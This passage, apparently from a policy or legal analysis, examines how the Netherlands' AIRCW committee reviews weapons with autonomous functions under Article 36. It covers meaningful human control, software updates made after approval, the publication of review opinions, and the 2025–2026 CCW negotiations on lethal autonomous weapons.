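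| Criterion | Favours more autonomy | Favours less |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Incoming missiles and other projectiles | People |
| Duration | Short use | Long use, during which civilians may arrive |
| Area | Small, with clearly defined targets | Large |
| Circumstances | Civilians kept out; no opponent able to interfere | Many civilians or civilian objects |
| Human-machine interaction | User understands the effects and can monitor and intervene | User cannot foresee the effects or follow the attack |

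The last row departs from the ministers' answer to D66. In 2016 the ministers had taken the lack of an abort function for granted, but the councils now wanted operators to be able to monitor a system remotely and intervene, especially when it might use lethal force. They also wanted designers to make the system switch itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area. The councils proposed these as possible criteria for regulation, not as conditions of lawfulness, but a reviewer who applied them would treat the lack of an abort function as a serious drawback.

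The government accepted most of this. In their *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, the foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), called the criteria a good basis for regulation and agreed that people can build control into several stages of a weapon's life. They declined to endorse a specific definition of meaningful human control, arguing that a missile approaching a ship on the open sea calls for a different degree of control from a chaotic fight in a crowded city.

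That is a good reason not to fix one degree of control, but a weaker reason to have no definition, because the three components of 2015 would fit both the ship and the city. The ministers also shifted the emphasis to "human judgment", which the councils had considered in 2015 and found narrower than control. The letter's paragraphs on the AIRCW do not mention the criteria, so it is unclear whether the committee should use them as a checklist. In an answer to parliament from the 2022–2023 session, published by the Tweede Kamer, the government repeated that states should ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the others, and that states still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system.

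### A software update after approval

A hypothetical case shows how much the test can help a reviewer. Suppose the Netherlands buys a loitering munition, which circles over an area until its camera recognises an armoured vehicle and then dives into it. The answers below are inferred from the Dutch rules and the councils' reports, not taken from an actual AIRCW review.

The first difficulty is that the committee reviews a weapon before anyone uses it, while control depends on how it is used. In 2016 the ministers wrote that no weapon possesses meaningful human control in itself, so a reviewer cannot certify that a munition has it. But reviewers can judge in advance when people would be able to exercise it. They can examine what the operator sees, whether an abort command works, and how often the camera makes mistakes in woods, villages and open fields. They can then approve the munition on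 conditions, such as a limit of 30 minutes' flight over an area without houses. The commander remains responsible for checking that the area is empty that day.

Most of the 2021 criteria can become measurable limits, which makes them useful here. The AIRCW has already set one such limit, a minimum firing distance for the FN-303 riot launcher. Limits on how long and how widely the munition may search would also answer part of PAX's complaint, because the reviewers would have set them in advance.

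Suppose the manufacturer retrains the recognition software a year after approval. The old version found 80% of camouflaged armoured vehicles and mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. The new one finds 95% but mistakes one in 200. If 400 civilian vehicles enter the camera's view, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.4 to 2. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the update as an improvement, but the AIRCW based its conditions on evidence about the old version.

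The Dutch rule on modifications is based on the effect on the target. Read literally, it does not cover this update, because the warhead damages whatever it hits exactly as before. A broader reading, consistent with the review of the M1156 kit, would also cover a change in which objects the munition hits. The purpose of the review supports the broader reading, because when a weapon selects its own targets, its compliance with the law on distinction depends heavily on the recognition software.

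Even on the broader reading, someone has to tell the reviewers about an update, which may arrive under an existing maintenance contract without a new purchase or a letter to parliament. The Asser model has the same gap, because it lists maintenance under deployment, where it provides for monitoring but no review. The AIRCW does have the power to act, because its founding decision in the Staatscourant covers the possession and "any use" of a weapon as well as its acquisition, and lets the committee give advice on its own initiative.

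The simplest remedy would be to approve a particular version of the software. The approval could require the ministry to report any change to target recognition and repeat the relevant tests before units install it. A small correction might need only a short check, while a retrained model would need a new opinion. This would delay updates when an opponent changes its camouflage every few weeks, and commanders would have reason to press for exceptions. Without these conditions, the forces could keep using the munition under an approval based on error rates that no longer apply.

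## Publication, legal basis and the promotion of reviews abroad

The ministry did not publish the AIRCW's opinions until 2020. Parliament and the public need to read them to check whether the armed forces keep to limits on flight time or software versions, and such limits protect civilians only if someone monitors compliance. In 2021 the AIV and CAVV asked the government to make the opinions easier to use and to press other countries to review their own weapons.

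### What the councils asked for

The AIV and CAVV made several requests in recommendation 4 of their second report and another in the body of the text. In June 2022 ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren partly accepted the recommendation.

The councils' main request was that the Netherlands urge other states to write the duty to review weapons into national law. Salima Belhaj, a D66 member of parliament, had called for the same in her May 2021 policy proposal (parliamentary paper 35 848), along with an international treaty, a ban on fully autonomous weapons and an end to Dutch investment in technology that would make them possible. The councils complained that she had not clearly separated fully autonomous from semi-autonomous systems, but they agreed with her about Article 36. They wanted states to meet their obligations while developing or buying a weapon, before anyone used it.

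The councils limited this request to semi-autonomous systems because they wanted states to ban fully autonomous ones. In practice, a state would have to examine both kinds, since it cannot know which kind a weapon is until someone has studied how it works.

The government had told Belhaj in July 2021 that it already encouraged other states to set up procedures like the AIRCW's. Hoekstra and Ollongren repeated this a year later, but wanted each state to choose between legislation and other means, to avoid unnecessary obstacles for countries that were just starting. The Netherlands was also in a weak position to insist on legislation, since its own committee is based on a ministerial decision.

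The councils acknowledged that no state has to share the results of its reviews, but advised states to give others "some kind of insight" into their assessments, because other countries could learn from them and openness would increase public support. They added that national legislation could include a duty to publish. The ministers took this as a call for mandatory full disclosure and rejected it, citing state security and commercial confidentiality. They said they would keep asking countries to share results where possible.

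The ministers refused more than the councils had asked for. The Open Government Act, which had come into force less than seven weeks before the ministers' letter, required publication but let officials black out sensitive passages.

The councils also wanted to strengthen the AIRCW and have it coordinate talks between the government, companies and scientific institutions. They gave no specific reason for this, though they argued elsewhere in the report that private companies drive the technology and increasingly set its standards. The ministers replied that coordination was a policy task and would obscure the committee's role as a legal reviewer. They were probably right, because a committee that had helped a company develop a weapon would find it awkward to reject that weapon.

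The councils praised the Netherlands for publishing the AIRCW's opinions but suggested a dedicated website and English versions for foreign partners. In their response to recommendation 4, the ministers noted that the opinions were online but did not address either suggestion. In a March 2024 article for the Lieber Institute, the AIRCW's secretary, Boddens Hosang, still described the opinions as available in Dutch.

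### Two promises without a date

Hoekstra and Ollongren offered to explore a legal basis for the AIRCW in a new act of parliament. At present, a defence minister can change the committee by issuing a new decision, as Hennis-Plasschaert did in 2014. If the committee had a statutory basis, a minister would need parliament's consent to change the statute, and parliament could add duties, such as a yearly report to both houses. The statute would make the committee independent only if it also changed the committee's membership.

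The ministers promised only to look into the possibility. Twenty months later, in March 2024, the committee's legal basis was still the 2014 decision, according to Boddens Hosang.

They also agreed to request an update of the councils' advice "at a future milestone". The councils had asked for an update in good time, along with an evaluation of whether the government's commitment to international regulation was producing results. In 2015 they had proposed a fresh look after five years, and the government requested it a few months early. The fifth anniversary of the second report was 3 December 2026. The government had timed its 2020 request partly for the UN conference that reviews the CCW every five years. The end of the next conference, in November 2026, would be an obvious milestone for another request.

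### How the opinions became public

Officials never formally classified the AIRCW's opinions but treated them as sensitive until 2019 because the opinions contained operational details and manufacturers' data. The ministry was willing to share the committee's work with other governments well before it released the opinions to the Dutch public.

The change began inside the ministry. According to Boddens Hosang, the committee advised the minister in 2019 to have all its earlier opinions checked for release. When officials finished the check in 2020, they recommended publishing almost all of them, with redactions where necessary, and publishing new opinions whenever possible. By then the ministry had made transparency a general aim, in a 2018 white paper and again in its *Defence Vision 2035*.

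The Open Government Act took effect on 1 May 2022, after the ministry had started publishing, so it does not explain why the ministry began. But the Act makes it harder for a later minister to stop, because it makes government information public unless an exception applies and requires agencies to publish as much as they can without waiting for a request.

Boddens Hosang described three legal grounds for withholding parts of an opinion. The first is national security, which can cover a weapon's detailed capabilities. He warned against applying it to everything the armed forces own, since tender documents, manufacturers' press releases and specialist magazines already reveal much. Officials should check what is already public before redacting anything, and they can put secret performance figures in a classified annex.

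The ministry may also withhold information to protect international relations. An ally may have supplied the information on condition that it stays secret, or American export rules may restrict it, although the sale itself is usually public knowledge. Commercial information, such as ingredients and manufacturing processes, may be withheld too. The ministry removed such details from some older opinions. Newer opinions no longer contain them because health and safety checks now take place separately.

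These rules work well for a baton or a guided rocket. They will be harder to apply to weapons that choose their own targets, because the facts an outsider most needs are also the ones an enemy could use. If an opinion disclosed that a loitering munition often fails to recognise vehicles under a certain kind of netting, opponents would cover their vehicles with it. If it gave a limit of 30 minutes over the search area, they would know how long to hide. The ministry could say that there is a limit and black out the number, but outsiders could not tell whether the limit was strict.

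Members of parliament might still see the number, because the government can let them read a document in confidence on condition that they do not refer to its contents in public debate. They could then question the minister privately but could not tell voters about any problem they found.

### What a published opinion can achieve

Boddens Hosang concluded that the benefits of openness "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations". Besides accountability and legitimacy, he saw two advantages for other countries. A state reviewing the same product can compare its work with the Dutch opinion, although it must still do its own review, and a state without a review procedure can see how one works.

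As secretary of the committee, he was assessing a system he helps to run, and he gave no example of a foreign reviewer using a Dutch opinion. Publishing only in Dutch makes such use less likely. Machine translation helps, but a lawyer comparing the exact terms of two reviews would want an official English text.

Accountability is a stronger reason to publish reviews. Because the ministry published the opinions on the M1156 artillery kit and the APKWS rocket, anyone can see how thin the evidence for the M1156 was and how loosely the working group worded its conditions for the APKWS. If the ministry had only announced that both weapons had passed, critics would have had little to examine.

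But critics cannot make the committee reconsider. A published opinion is still one ministry's judgement of its own equipment, and the minister can approve a weapon without any outside body's agreement. Two states could apply Article 36 to the same loitering munition and reach opposite results because only one required an abort function, and publishing their reviews would reveal the disagreement without resolving it.

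Austria has raised a broader version of this concern. Its delegate warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The warning was about autonomous weapons in general, but it applies especially to reviews, because Article 36 leaves each state to judge for itself. States would need shared criteria as well as openness to reduce these differences.

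### Promoting reviews abroad

The Dutch councils had proposed a way towards such criteria in 2015. In recommendation 10 they asked the government to work within the CCW for an "interpretative guide" explaining how existing law applies to the use of autonomous weapons. The guide could also collect good practice on the role of meaningful human control in Article 36 reviews. In recommendation 5 they asked the Netherlands to argue for wider use of reviews, more openness about their outcomes and more exchange of information between states.

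Ministers Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert agreed in their March 2016 letter to the Tweede Kamer, writing that the Netherlands had already promoted Article 36 in the CCW in 2014 and 2015 and would propose the guide at the experts' meeting that April. The meeting evidently did not produce the guide the councils wanted, because in 2021 they called for an international guide again. They now wanted it to cover development and procurement as well as use, and to help companies as well as states. But they did not include it among their ten numbered recommendations, around which ministers organised their 2022 reply.

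Dutch diplomats made more progress in explaining how reviews work. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a working paper to the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. It described the review process, its benefits and some of its difficulties, and encouraged states to share their experience, as the ICRC had done in 2003. This required much less of other governments than agreeing on a common interpretation of the law would have.

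The Netherlands (2019) went further in a statement to the same group that April. Its diplomat Reint Vogelaar wanted more states to introduce Article 36 procedures and to give meaningful human control an important role in them. He also wanted more openness about the results, which states could publish or show to other governments in confidence. The Netherlands was recommending more openness than it practised, since its own ministry had not yet released its opinions.

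Vogelaar also told the group that the ministry informs parliament of the review's outcome on meaningful human control whenever it buys weapons with autonomous functions. If he described the practice correctly, parliament receives more than ministers promised in 2016, when they committed only to mentioning the review.

Later in 2019, the CCW's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which concerns weapon reviews. That principle repeated a duty that parties to Additional Protocol I already had, and was at most a political commitment for countries outside the Protocol, such as the United States. The AIV and CAVV found the principles too broad and thought they contained no real rules.

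Reviews mattered a great deal to Dutch diplomacy in this period because the government considered existing law sufficient. In 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren abandoned that position and supported an explicit ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for example in a new protocol to the CCW. Reviews then became one part of a larger Dutch programme.

### The expert group's text

The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the CCW's expert group from 2024 to 2026. The group's task was to agree on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. When the group had two sessions left, In den Bosch told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in the Netherlands' statement *UNGA 1C80*, that states needed clear measures wherever existing law fell short. As chair, however, he had to find wording that every delegation could accept.

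The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), his draft of 18 December 2025, contained two paragraphs on reviews. The first largely repeated Article 36 and encouraged a voluntary exchange of "relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial restrictions. This is weaker than what the Dutch councils wanted in 2015 and Vogelaar requested in 2019, because a state can describe its procedure without disclosing any results.

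The draft's second paragraph was more useful. Under it, states should review any modification that has a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This plainly covers a software update that changes only what the weapon recognises, whereas the Dutch rule on modifications leaves it unclear whether such an update needs review. Governments could still argue about smaller changes, because the draft did not define "significant".

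Under both paragraphs, states only "should" do these things, in addition to their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign that PAX helped to found, objected in March that Article 36 already makes reviews compulsory. It wanted the group to delete the reference to additional obligations so that the whole section could become the basis for binding rules.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement of 128 states the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December wording therefore shows what the group was considering and may differ from what it adopted. In *UN Talks on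 Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also found that the report did not reflect all the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

A late change in how the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system could affect what states have to review. The December draft called it a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components, while the adopted text refers to components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the older wording covered only components a weapon needs to function. On this reading, it would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it.

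According to Sari, the new wording could include any sensor or analysis software that can feed information to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review it under Article 36. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, Dutch practice would change considerably, since the AIRCW examines devices intended to cause harm and does not review platforms in isolation. But a description in a non-binding CCW report does not redefine a "means of warfare" in another treaty. The Netherlands could keep the present scope of its reviews, though it would have to explain why a targeting network that the group counts as part of a weapon needs no review.

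### The 2026 Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Brazil but not the Netherlands, went further by proposing negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. The conference therefore created no new binding duty to review weapons or publish the results.

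Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. In September Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The CCW works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Hoekstra and Ollongren knew this when they chose the CCW in 2022, but they doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would be effective.

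That argument applies more strongly to a ban than to weapon reviews. A ban that Russia ignores would leave Dutch soldiers facing weapons that their own side had given up. A Dutch review is useful whether or not Russia conducts one. The Netherlands also needs nobody's consent to translate its opinions into English or to compare test results with an ally that is buying the same munition.
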